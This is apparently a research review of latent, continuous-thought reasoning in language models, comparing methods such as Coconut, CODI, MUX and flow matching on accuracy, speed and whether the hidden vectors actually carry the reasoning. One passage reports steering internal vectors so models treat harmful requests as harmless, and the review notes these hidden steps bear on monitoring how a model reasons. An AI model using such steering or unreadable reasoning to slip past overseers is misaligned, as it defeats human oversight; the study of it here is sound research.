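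*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, July 2026) does this without a decoder. Its target for each thought is a weighted mixture of the tokens in the corresponding step, where each token weighs 0.9 times as much as the one before. For the step "3+3=6", the mixture is 44% "3", 22% "+", 18% "=" and 16% "6". The declining weights record the order of the tokens. With equal weights, "3+3=6" and "6=3+3" would give the same mixture, and in an ablation equal weights lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. MUX also keeps CODI's matching at the colon.

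The flow-matching method that Ouali and colleagues published in October 2026 generates all its reasoning vectors together. An encoder first learns to compress each written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. The reasoning model then learns to refine random noise, over several steps, into the eight vectors that fit the question. In a second phase, the model generates solutions to new questions and trains on those with correct answers.

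### Larger models and harder problems

The table gives GSM8K accuracy for models trained on reasoning chains written only as equations. The first four columns of scores come from Suleymanzade and colleagues, who took some of the scores from earlier papers. The last two columns come from Ouali and colleagues.

| Base model | Written chain | CODI | SIM-CoT | MUX | Written chain (Ouali) | Flow matching |
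|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | – | – | – | 59.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 61.6% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 72.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.7% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 68.1% | – | – |

Newer methods have narrowed the gap at each model size, but written chains still score higher on every model except GPT-2. MUX scores 4.0 points above written chains on GPT-2, but 4.9 below at 1 billion parameters, 6.5 below at 3 billion and 3.6 below at 8 billion. The smaller gap at 8 billion is hard to interpret because written chains gain only 0.2 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The training recipe or the terse style of the examples probably limits the 8-billion-parameter model more than its ability does.

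The gap between CODI and written reasoning depends on more than model size. When Ouali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with CODI, it scored 39.1%, 20.6 points below the written chain. The gap was much narrower for both the smaller GPT-2 and the larger Llama models.

MUX's lead over written reasoning on GPT-2 is weak evidence that reasoning in language hurts performance, because the baseline that writes out its steps gets only plain fine-tuning, and Suleymanzade and colleagues suggest that MUX's training targets help the model generalize. CODI and MUX each train a single network both to write out its steps and to reason in vectors, so comparing its vector reasoning with its own written reasoning would be a closer comparison than using a separate model.

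It's unclear whether the gap widens on harder problems, because these papers hardly test any. Their hardest math set is GSM-Hard, which uses the GSM8K questions with larger numbers. In Ouali and colleagues' results, flow matching at 3 billion parameters retains 90% of the written chain's accuracy on GSM8K but only 73% on GSM-Hard (15.2% against 20.8%). At 1 billion, it retains about 95% on GSM8K and 93% on GSM-Hard, and MUX at 8 billion is slightly ahead of the written chain on GSM-Hard, 17.1% to 16.5%. Larger numbers make each calculation harder without adding steps, so even a clear trend here would be weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

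Latent methods sometimes score higher than written reasoning on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. MUX scored 80.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.1% for the written chain. But at 3 billion parameters, flow matching scored 66.2%, compared with 73.4% for its written baseline.

Search problems fit the theory better. Suleymanzade and colleagues drew five cards numbered 1 to 5 and asked whether adding, subtracting and multiplying them from left to right could make 24. MUX answered 88.7% correctly and a written chain 84.3%. On the plus-and-minus problem from the CoT2 experiments, MUX scored 99.6% and the written chain 84.6%. MUX had one thought per level of the search, too few to check every possibility one at a time. But five cards allow only 3⁴ = 81 sequences of operations, so a longer written chain could have listed them all.

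### From tokens saved to time saved

The most striking reduction in reasoning length comes from a multilingual test of CODI. In *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?*, Bashir, Shomali and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2-1B on problems in English, German, French, Chinese and Urdu. CODI used six continuous thoughts, while written chains averaged about 176 tokens on GSM8K and 299 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. This made CODI's reasoning about 29 times shorter on GSM8K and 50 times shorter on CommonsenseQA.

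Much of this compression comes from the wordiness of the written chains, which were full sentences and averaged 154 tokens on GSM8K even in English. Suleymanzade and colleagues put the reference chains in the same dataset at 62 tokens, and the version with bare equations at 25. Six thoughts would compress the reference chains about 10 times and the bare equations about 4 times.

Models can also be more accurate when they write shorter reasoning. In the CODI paper, Llama 3.2-1B scored 54.1% when trained to reason in sentences and 61.6% when trained to write equations. Whether a latent method outperforms written reasoning can therefore depend on the written baseline. A version of MUX that refines 24 thoughts in parallel scored 57.2% after training on sentences, which is 4.0 points above the model trained to write out the same sentences and 4.4 points below the one trained to write equations.

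After training on all five languages, written chains were more accurate than CODI on GSM8K in English (52.2% against 47.9%) and French, but CODI was more accurate in German, Chinese and Urdu (35.0% against 30.9%). The English result may understate how well CODI can do, because CODI discards the last sentence of each training chain and 28% of the English training chains had only one sentence. CODI had no reasoning to learn from in those examples.

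When Bashir and colleagues left Urdu out of the training data, CODI scored 12.3% on Urdu, while written chains scored 6.8%. The written chains averaged 503 tokens, close to the limit of 512, which suggests that the model often failed to finish. The gap therefore seems to reflect a broken baseline more than a disadvantage of reasoning in words. CODI also led in every language on CommonsenseQA, but Suleymanzade and colleagues leave that test out because latent methods give unreliable results on it.

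Savings in time are usually smaller than savings in tokens or passes. The table converts several results from these papers into comparisons with the written chain in the same experiment.

| Method and task | Reduction in tokens or passes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GSM8K | 3.0× | 2.9× |
| Coconut, ProntoQA | 10.3× | 7.7× |
| CODI, equations | 3.1× | 2.7× |
| CODI, sentences | 7.8× | 5.9× |
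| CODI, timed by Ouali and colleagues | 4.0× | 2.0× |
| Flow matching, 2 refinement steps | 6.0× | 3.9× |
| Flow matching, 20 refinement steps | 0.6× | 0.6× |

The difference arises because every method has to read the question and write the answer. In the timings by Ouali and colleagues, a model with no reasoning takes 40 milliseconds per question, and one that writes a chain takes 267. Even if latent reasoning took no time, it could make the model at most 6.7 times faster on these questions, though the maximum speedup would be larger if the written chains were longer.

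Whether flow matching is faster than writing out the reasoning steps depends on the accuracy a developer wants. The model scores 57.4% in 68 milliseconds with two refinement steps. Using twenty steps raises the score to 59.1%, about the same as the written chain's 59.3% in that test, but takes 461 milliseconds, which is longer than writing the chain.

Using more thoughts does not necessarily make Coconut more accurate. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Coconut, varying the number of thoughts.

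| Continuous thoughts | GSM8K accuracy | Speedup over a written chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65% | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48% | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29% | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35% | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.65% | 1.38× |

Coconut's accuracy stayed near 32% while most of its speed advantage disappeared. The written chain scored 60.5% and a model with no reasoning scored 34.1%, so Coconut's thoughts did not improve accuracy on this base model at any length. Ouali and colleagues found a similar limit when they ran trained Llama models for twelve thoughts instead of the usual six. Coconut's accuracy did not change, and CODI's fell by about a point.

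### The cost of training in sequence

Training on a written chain takes one forward pass per example, because the text already contains every token and the model can process all positions at once. Continuous thoughts must be computed in order, because each depends on the one before. Coconut therefore needs n + 1 sequential forward passes for n thoughts, and training has to backpropagate through all of them.

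Amos and colleagues timed a training step on a 128-token input and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of thoughts, increasing about tenfold at ten thoughts. They processed one example at a time, which may exaggerate the difference. Sequential training is still a serious obstacle to long latent chains, because a thousand thoughts would take 1,001 passes per example.

The methods rank differently by how much arithmetic their training requires. Suleymanzade and colleagues estimate this from the length of each training example, which averages 55 tokens for the question, 25 for the equations and 8 for the answer. An example with written steps has 88 positions and a Coconut example with six thoughts has 69, so Coconut needs about 0.8 times as much arithmetic. CODI processes both versions, so it needs 1.8 times as much as training on written steps, and SIM-CoT's decoder raises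 this to about 2.1 times. MUX needs about as much arithmetic as CODI. These estimates cover a single training step and leave out the number of steps and the time lost to running passes in sequence.

Amos and colleagues' Thinking States method avoids the sequential passes by keeping the intermediate thoughts in words. The model reads the question in small chunks. After each chunk, a small added module can write a short thought, such as "10 × 12 = 120", which a second module compresses into vectors and adds to the next chunk. Because the correct thoughts are known text, the model can train on all the chunks at once, and training time stays nearly constant as the number of chunks grows.

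Thinking States scored 42.2% on GSM8K, about ten points above Coconut and 18 below a written chain of thought, and ran 2.66 times as fast as the written chain. On questions that require combining two facts, it matched the written chain's accuracy and was about 1.2 times as fast. Part of its lower accuracy on GSM8K arises because it starts reasoning before it has seen what the question asks. When Amos and colleagues repeated the final question at the start of each problem it had got wrong, its overall score rose to 48.7%.

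Thinking States had its largest advantage in tracking a coin through a series of flips. After training on problems with at most 10 operations, it was 98.4% accurate on problems with 10 to 100. The written chain scored 12.4%, far worse than guessing, so it probably failed to produce a usable answer on most of the longer problems. Thinking States also produces its thoughts in words, so this gap is weak evidence about the drawbacks of reasoning in language. But it suggests that accuracy can depend heavily on when a model writes and how it carries the result forward.

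### Unequal tuning and written teachers

Researchers generally put less work into the written baselines than into the latent methods. Ouali and colleagues compared 66 versions of the encoder and decoder for their flow-matching method, and tuned the reasoning model separately. They also trained the flow model on 216,000 extra solutions written by a larger model and 100,000 new questions with answers. The written baseline trained only on the original 385,000 examples, for ten passes through the data. In its first phase alone, the flow model processed about 15.4 million examples, four times as many as the baseline.

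A model that writes out its reasoning steps could use the same extra material and train on its own correct solutions, as the flow model did in its final phase. That phase raised the flow model's score at 1 billion parameters from 55.3% to 59.1%, a larger gain than the 3.4 points that separate the flow model from the written chain. The model with written steps might gain less from such training, but any gain would widen the gap.

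The main result also depends on the baseline. Ouali and colleagues report that flow matching reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at a quarter of the latency. This compares flow matching's accuracy of 57.4% with the 59.3% of a step-writing model that other researchers had released. Their own step-writing model scored 62.5%, and flow matching reaches 92% of that.

All of these experiments also use small models and very short chains. The GSM8K solutions average 3.3 steps, and half of the equation chains have 21 tokens or fewer. Replacing longer chains could save more time, but errors in the continuous thoughts would also have more steps to build up. The results with 21 thoughts provide no evidence that current training methods can use the extra length.

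The successful latent methods in these experiments learn from written reasoning. In an ablation of MUX on Llama 3.2-1B, accuracy was 48.2% when all six thoughts had a written step as their target and 32.7% when none did. A model with no reasoning scores 30.9%. Projecting a trained MUX thought onto the vocabulary and taking the five most likely tokens recovers 69% of the tokens in the matching written step, so the thoughts stay close to the text. These methods therefore mainly test how far a model can compress reasoning that already exists as text. A model might find useful steps that have no good written form, but it would need another training signal, such as a reward for correct answers.

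## Tests of whether the hidden steps do the work

Coconut's high score on ProsQA is evidence that reasoning in words holds a model back only if the vectors help produce the answers. The model might instead find the answer while reading the question, without using the vectors. Coconut's lead over a written chain would then come from its training or from a weak baseline. The controls in the Coconut paper already suggested this, since models trained on the same curriculum without vectors did almost as well on ProsQA. Later studies tested trained models by changing or removing the vectors and checking whether the answers changed.

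### Ways to test a hidden step

The simplest test is to skip the latent steps at test time, so that the model answers straight after the question. Other tests add random noise to the latent steps or replace them with those from another problem. In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two problems with different answers, copies some internal vectors from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves toward the first answer. A matched control is a separate model trained on the same data and schedule but without the feature being tested. For its experiments on graph problems, *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains one control with the curriculum but no continuous thoughts, and another with continuous thoughts but no curriculum.

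*CALR* (2026) distinguishes tests that change the content of the thoughts from tests that disrupt the channel carrying them. Swapping in thoughts from another problem changes the content but still gives the model the kind of input it is used to. Replacing the thoughts with random vectors or removing them gives the model unfamiliar input, and it may fail for that reason alone.

A chess experiment in *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. A 14-billion-parameter model with latent thoughts chose legal moves in 61% of positions. Replacing every thought with the same fixed vector, which contains no information about the board, made no detectable difference. Removing the thoughts lowered the rate slightly, while replacing them with zeros lowered it to 9%. The test with zeros alone would misleadingly suggest that the thoughts are essential.

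### Deleting the thoughts

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B separately on ProsQA and GSM8K. They used Coconut, CODI, a pause-token control, and a "mixed-stage" Coconut, which draws some examples from other stages of the curriculum throughout training. At test time, they deleted the thoughts (or the pause tokens).

| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts deleted | GSM8K | Thoughts deleted |
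|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written chain | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| GPT-2, pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Llama, written chain | 96.8% | – | 53.3% | – |
| Llama, pause tokens | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
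| Llama, mixed-stage Coconut | 99.8% | 99.8% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama, CODI | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

On ProsQA, deleting the hidden steps barely lowers accuracy, except in the mixed-stage GPT-2 model. The written-reasoning baseline also improves greatly with a better base model. Coconut leads it by 19.0 points on GPT-2 but by only 2.8 on Llama, so most of the original gap reflects GPT-2's difficulty writing out this kind of reasoning.

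On arithmetic, by contrast, both models depend on their thoughts. Coconut on GPT-2 loses 28.0 points without them, and CODI loses 16.2. These drops overstate what the thoughts add, though. Coconut without thoughts scores 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly. On Llama, deleting the pause tokens lowers the score by 22.9 points, although those tokens are the same for every problem and feed nothing back. A model can evidently come to depend on the extra positions. With both left intact, Coconut beats the pause-token control by 9.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.4 on Llama, which is a better estimate of what the feedback adds.

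The mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 does better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts. One likely reason is that its training keeps some examples with written steps, so it goes back to writing out steps when the thoughts are removed. Its score without them, 39.1%, is close to the written chain's 41.9%. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, saw a similarly trained Coconut write out the remaining steps when given fewer thoughts.

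In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) made a stricter comparison by training each network to answer the same problems directly, after written steps and after latent thoughts. On ProsQA, the direct mode scored within 0.4 points of the latent mode in every case. On GSM8K, Coconut's latent mode was also within a point of its direct mode with GPT-2 and Llama. CODI's latent mode scored 5.9 points higher than its direct mode with GPT-2 and 2.4 points lower with Llama. Written steps beat latent thoughts on GSM8K in all four networks, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

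These results suggest that the latent thoughts help less with arithmetic than the deletion test implies. But training both modes in one network may have hurt the latent mode more. Coconut on GPT-2 trailed written steps by 19.2 points in the shared network, but by 8.5 when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the two separately.

### Noise and closer supervision

Cui and colleagues tested Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. CoLaR averages the vectors of every few tokens in a written chain (five in these experiments) and trains the model to produce those averages as its latent steps. With no latent steps, the other three methods kept nearly all their accuracy on ProsQA, while CoLaR fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. On GSM8K, CoLaR's accuracy fell almost to zero. CODI on Llama still scored about 30%, roughly the same as Llama trained to answer directly.

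In a second test, they added noise to either the last thought before the answer or the last token of the written chain. The noise vector was more than 100 times as long as a typical thought vector. Each cell gives accuracy before and after adding the noise.

| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% | 34.1% → 3.8% | 97.8% → 89.0% |
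| CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 43.6% → 8.9% | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100.0% → 97.6% | 42.2% → 7.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% | 18.4% → 2.8% | 77.5% → 46.8% |
| Written chain | 61.7% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% | 43.6% → 0.1% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

Cui and colleagues interpret the contrast with written chains as a sign that latent models take shortcuts, finding answers without the step-by-step reasoning the task is supposed to require. The collapse of the written chains only weakly supports this, because a ProsQA question has two possible answers, and a model that had merely lost its reasoning would still get about half right. A score near zero suggests that the noise stopped the model from writing a usable answer. The latent results are more informative, because a model that keeps 99.4% accuracy after such a disturbance doesn't need the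 disturbed thought.

Different training can make Coconut depend on its latent thoughts. Cui and colleagues reused examples from earlier training stages in later ones, and in the early stages trained the model to predict only the next step, so that it did not keep seeing the final answer. This version scored 93.6% on ProsQA and 4.4% under noise. The model can therefore reason in vectors on this task and still score higher than GPT-2 with a written chain. It was less accurate than the original Coconut, which hardly uses its latent thoughts. Reusing earlier examples also raised Coconut's GSM8K score on GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1%, which means that much of its deficit against written reasoning came from a flaw in the curriculum.

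The paper proposes that closer supervision of the thoughts discourages shortcuts but leaves less room for several hypotheses at once. To measure variety, the researchers sampled 100 final answers per GSM8K problem and counted the different ones. On GPT-2, the averages were 15.8 for the improved Coconut, 13.6 for SIM-CoT, 13.0 for CODI and 3.2 for CoLaR.

Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from CoLaR on GPT-2, by far the least accurate model in the group. On Llama, CoLaR produced more variety than CODI (7.6 answers against 6.4). SIM-CoT also has a written target for every thought, yet its performance on ProsQA barely depends on them. The kind of supervision seems to matter at least as much as its strength.

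### Larger models

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by swapping the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when it was given another question's written chain, but barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when it was given another question's continuous thoughts. Across the four models, the swap lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points with written reasoning and by at most 3.4 points with Coconut's continuous thoughts.

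The researchers also tried to steer the models by shifting internal vectors so that the models would treat a harmful request as harmless. On Llama 3 8B, this produced the intended change in 50% of cases when applied to the written chain of thought and 5% when applied to the latent thoughts. The difference was much smaller on Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% compared with 9.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trained the models for these tests on ProntoQA, the easier logic set, where Coconut does not need its thoughts either. So it isn't surprising that thoughts learned there contribute little to exam questions on other subjects. The results show that latent steps can go unused in a large model, but not how a large model would use them after training on a task that requires them.

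The researchers also planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, option C was the right answer to about 75% of the MMLU training questions. A Coconut model trained on this data chose C in about 70% of its errors on a balanced test, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. In another, they added a passage full of hints about the answer to each question in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The trained model scored almost 100% when the test passage hinted at the right answer, 13% without a passage and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong one.

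This is severe shortcut learning, but the experiment did not include a model trained on the same data for equally long with written reasoning throughout, and such a model might learn the same shortcuts. The researchers note that errors jumped when the first latent tokens entered training, after one epoch of purely written reasoning. But by then the model had also seen the biased examples a second time.

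Larger models can still depend on their thoughts to answer correctly. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that models with 8 and 14 billion parameters lost accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, when the researchers added noise to the models' thoughts, replaced them, reordered them or cut them short.

### What the thoughts contain in arithmetic

Removing thoughts one at a time shows more about what each one does than deleting them all at once. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six thoughts to zero at a time in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. In several models this changed 10–20% of the answers on GSM8K, with smaller effects in stronger base models. On CommonsenseQA it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some steps affected the answers much more than others. Zeros are unfamiliar inputs,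 as in the chess experiment, so the comparison between tasks is more reliable than the percentages.

Li and colleagues also measured how a change to one step affects the model's prediction at later steps. In written reasoning, a change mostly affects the next step, whereas in latent reasoning the effect often skips intermediate steps. In Coconut, it frequently goes directly from an early thought to the last. Coconut's six thoughts therefore do not closely resemble six written steps that each build on the one before.

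Even so, the thoughts often contain familiar intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each thought into its ten most likely tokens and looked for the numbers of a reference solution in the right order. When they also allowed numbers from the question, they found a complete solution for 65–93% of correctly answered GSM8K problems, compared with 2–8% for solutions taken from other problems. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that CODI stores the two intermediate values of three-step problems in its third and fifth thoughts.

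Finding a number in a thought does not prove that the model uses it there. In tests by Aswal and colleagues on GPT-2, correct intermediate values appeared more often in the pause-token control, which has no feedback, than in CODI.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested directly whether a model uses its hidden steps. They trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the running value by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the final step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves an answer of 39. They changed the second input, then patched in the vectors for individual hidden steps, or "thoughts", from the original run. Patching the first thought restored the original answer in about 80% of cases, and patching the second,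 in the model's earlier layers, restored it in about 70%. Patching later thoughts never restored it, so the model had already used the intermediate value. The last input affected the answer without passing through the thoughts.

With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values could be recovered from the thoughts. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead of 50, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became faint or disappeared. Their explanation is that division by 50 often erases earlier information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so much of the earlier information no longer affects the answer. With a prime, every multiplication except by zero keeps different earlier values distinct. CODI thus seems to work through short problems step by step but struggles on long ones where every step affects the answer, which is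 where extra serial depth should help most.

### The dispute over latent search

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's hidden steps on ProsQA as a breadth-first search, which follows all paths one link at a time. They based this on the probabilities of the next nodes, which were spread out at first and later concentrated on the right path.

Aswal and colleagues repeated this measurement across the test set and found the same pattern in the pause-token control, which feeds no hidden state back. On GPT-2, the mixed-stage Coconut, which does feed hidden states back, showed the reverse pattern. The pattern therefore depends more on the curriculum than on the feedback, so it is not evidence that the vectors carry out a search.

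Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for evidence of search in the latent steps of GPT-2 and three small open models from the SmolLM2 family. Deleting the latent thoughts lowered these fine-tuned models' ProsQA scores by at most one point. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first latent step, which suggests that the model computes it while reading the question and then copies it forward.

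The same study found signs of search in small models trained from scratch on a symbolic version of ProsQA, without ordinary text. Their thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its neighbors, and a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without the thoughts. Width mattered more than depth, as the theory of superposition predicts. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers and vectors of length 768 scored 96.0%. The one with twelve layers and vectors of length 320 scored 72.4%, only slightly above the 70.0% it scored without thoughts.

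Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining on text teaches a model to settle on one word in its last layers, which destroys any mixture of words. In Pythia-1B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, this tendency grew steadily during pretraining. Fine-tuned models may therefore fail to search because they started as language models. If so, this failure accounts for part of the latent method's shortfall, and reasoning in language could be a greater disadvantage than results from these models suggest.

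Cui and colleagues tested whether their improved Coconut performs a search on arithmetic problems by running it for a few thoughts and then sampling 100 written continuations. After one thought, the continuations began with 18.8 different next steps on average, compared with 3.7 after one written step. The average rose only to 20.4 after two thoughts and fell to 15.8 after five. A full breadth-first search would keep adding possibilities, so the model seems to discard some as it goes.

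This variety did not make the model's most common answer more accurate. After one thought, at least one of Coconut's 100 continuations was right for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% for the written version. But the most common answer was right for 44.2% of problems with Coconut and 44.1% with the written version, and after five steps the written version led by 43.6% to 39.4%. The comparison also favors Coconut on variety, because all 100 written samples had to start with the same most likely steps. Sampling the written chains from the beginning would have produced more varied answers.

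Whether several answers seem to stay open can also depend on how researchers read the thoughts. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different runs. When they scored each answer in its normal format, one answer dominated from the first steps, but when they fed the thought into a separate test prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the last step.

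### More than one route to an answer

Aswal and colleagues argue that a model's ability to answer without its thoughts doesn't prove that the thoughts are unused. Language models often have several internal circuits that can produce the same answer, and when one is missing another may take over. A model might use its thoughts whenever they are present and rely on the question alone only when they are missing.

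To test this, they found the directions within each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions left accuracy on ProsQA unchanged, but strongly amplifying them changed many answers from both Coconut and the pause-token control, far more than amplifying random directions did. The thoughts are therefore connected to the answer even where the model doesn't need them. This doesn't show that the model normally uses them, since they amplified the directions by up to 100 times, well beyond anything the model would produce itself.

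Their patching experiment found no sign that the model normally uses its latent thoughts on ProsQA. Restoring the original thoughts while the model worked on a different question did not help recover the original answer, but restoring the vectors at the question did. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together recovered the original answer well for both Coconut and CODI on GPT-2. On Llama, it still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut.

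The objection matters for understanding or monitoring how a model reasons. It matters much less for measuring the disadvantage of reasoning in language, which depends on how much accuracy a developer would lose by doing without the vectors. If the model can reach the same accuracy without them, the developer loses none, even if the model normally uses them.

### Which scores remain usable

The ProsQA results provide little evidence that reasoning in language hurts performance. On GPT-2, a version that feeds back no hidden states scores within 2.6 points of Coconut, a difference that could be due to chance, and on Llama it scores slightly higher than Coconut. The written chain trails far behind Coconut on GPT-2, but so does CODI, which also reasons in vectors. On Llama, CODI matches Coconut and the written chain comes within 3 points of it.

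With GPT-2, CODI matches written chain-of-thought on GSM8K and scores 16 points lower without its latent thoughts, so its six vectors do replace most of a longer written solution. The time they save is fair evidence that written reasoning takes extra time for a small model on short problems. With Llama, CODI also skips the written steps, but it scores 8.7 points lower than written chain-of-thought. None of the latent models in these GSM8K comparisons clearly beats its written counterpart, so their scores are no evidence that reasoning in language lowers accuracy on arithmetic. These tests also leave out MUX and flow matching, two of the strongest recent methods, so it's still unknown how much of their accuracy depends on their vectors.

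## Reinforcement learning with continuous thoughts

Reinforcement learning lets a latent model train without written solutions to copy. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. In principle, the model could find useful steps that have no written form. Reinforcement learning can also handle much longer reasoning than Coconut's, which uses about six thoughts. The models below use hundreds or thousands of steps.

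### Soft thinking without training

The simplest way to give a model soft tokens is to change how it runs without changing its weights. *Soft Thinking* (2025) does this by feeding the probability-weighted mixture of word embeddings back into the model at each step, until the most likely next token is the one that ends the reasoning. The paper reported higher accuracy and shorter reasoning.

Later tests mostly failed to reproduce the gain. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2-3B, without further training, scored 71.4% on GSM8K when reasoning in words and 68.4% when reasoning in mixtures. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned Gemma2-2B to write out its reasoning. Switching to mixtures at test time lowered its score on all four of their math benchmarks (from 44.7% to 41.6% on GSM8K).

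As Butt and colleagues recount, Wu and colleagues (2025) explained in *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners* that a model given a mixture of tokens responds mostly to the most likely one. If the input is 60% "add" and 40% "multiply", the model continues roughly as if it had read "add". The next mixture then leans further toward continuations of "add", so the result is close to always picking the most likely word. The theoretical case for soft tokens assumed that a mixture of inputs produces the matching mixture of predictions, but ordinary pretrained models do not behave that way.

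Wu and colleagues found that adding randomness to the mixtures restored some of the benefit. But in *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), even this noisy version averaged 0.2 to 1.8 points below ordinary reasoning on all three untrained models. A model probably has to learn to use mixtures before they help.

### Giving the reward something to choose between

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and gets it right once. A common training rule compares each attempt's score with the average score of the others. The correct attempt scores 1 against an average of 0, so training raises the probability of every token in it. Each failed attempt scores 0 against an average of 1/3, so training lowers the probability of its tokens.

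The reinforcement learning rule raises or lowers the probability of the choices a model made in each attempt at a question. It works only if the attempts differ and the model assigns a probability to each choice. Written reasoning meets both conditions because the model samples its words. A continuous thought is a fixed function of the question and the earlier thoughts, so every attempt would produce the same vectors, and there is no probability to raise or lower.

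Butt and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to each soft token. If s is the mixture that the model computed and ŝ is the noisy version it passed on, then

log probability of ŝ = −‖ŝ − s‖² / (2σ²) + a constant,

where σ sets the size of the noise. When an attempt succeeds, training moves the mixtures toward the noisy vectors that the attempt used. The added cost is small, and the model can train on chains of up to 512 soft tokens.

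They also tested "fuzzy" tokens, made by concentrating almost all of the mixture's weight on one word and then adding the same noise. A fuzzy token is nearly an ordinary word embedding plus noise, so comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of noise from the effect of mixing words.

Zheng and colleagues object that this kind of noise makes it hard to assign credit. The vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so different mixtures of tokens can produce the same vector, and a reward for that vector does not determine which tokens' probabilities should change. SofT-GRPO therefore adds noise earlier, drawing it from the Gumbel distribution and adding it to the logarithm of each token's probability. With Gumbel noise, picking the token with the highest noisy score is equivalent to sampling from the original probabilities. SofT-GRPO converts the noisy scores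 into weights for a mixture, then trains the token probabilities to make the noisy scores that led to success more likely.

For "add" at 60% and "multiply" at 40%, the logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding noise of, say, 0.2 and 0.5 gives scores of −0.31 and −0.42. SofT-GRPO divides these scores by a temperature of 0.1 before converting them into weights, which gives a mixture of 74% "add" and 26% "multiply". A mixture this even is rare, because in this example one of the two words receives at least 90% of the weight about nine times out of ten. When Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25, which spreads the weights more evenly, training collapsed. They suspect that the model was receiving inputs too unlike the word embeddings it was trained on. The method therefore works only while its soft tokens stay close to single words.

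Other designs get their randomness from discrete choices. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, 2025) combines hidden states with sampled words, so the words supply the randomness and the method needs no written chains of thought to learn from. Invented symbols can also supply randomness, because a model can sample them just as it samples words.

### Training with soft tokens, then reasoning in words

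Butt and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-3B with ordinary, fuzzy and soft tokens. The training problems came from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) or DeepScaleR (a larger mixed collection). Every version used the same rewards, 4,000 training steps and 32 attempts per question. They tuned the learning rate separately for ordinary and fuzzy training and arrived at the same values.

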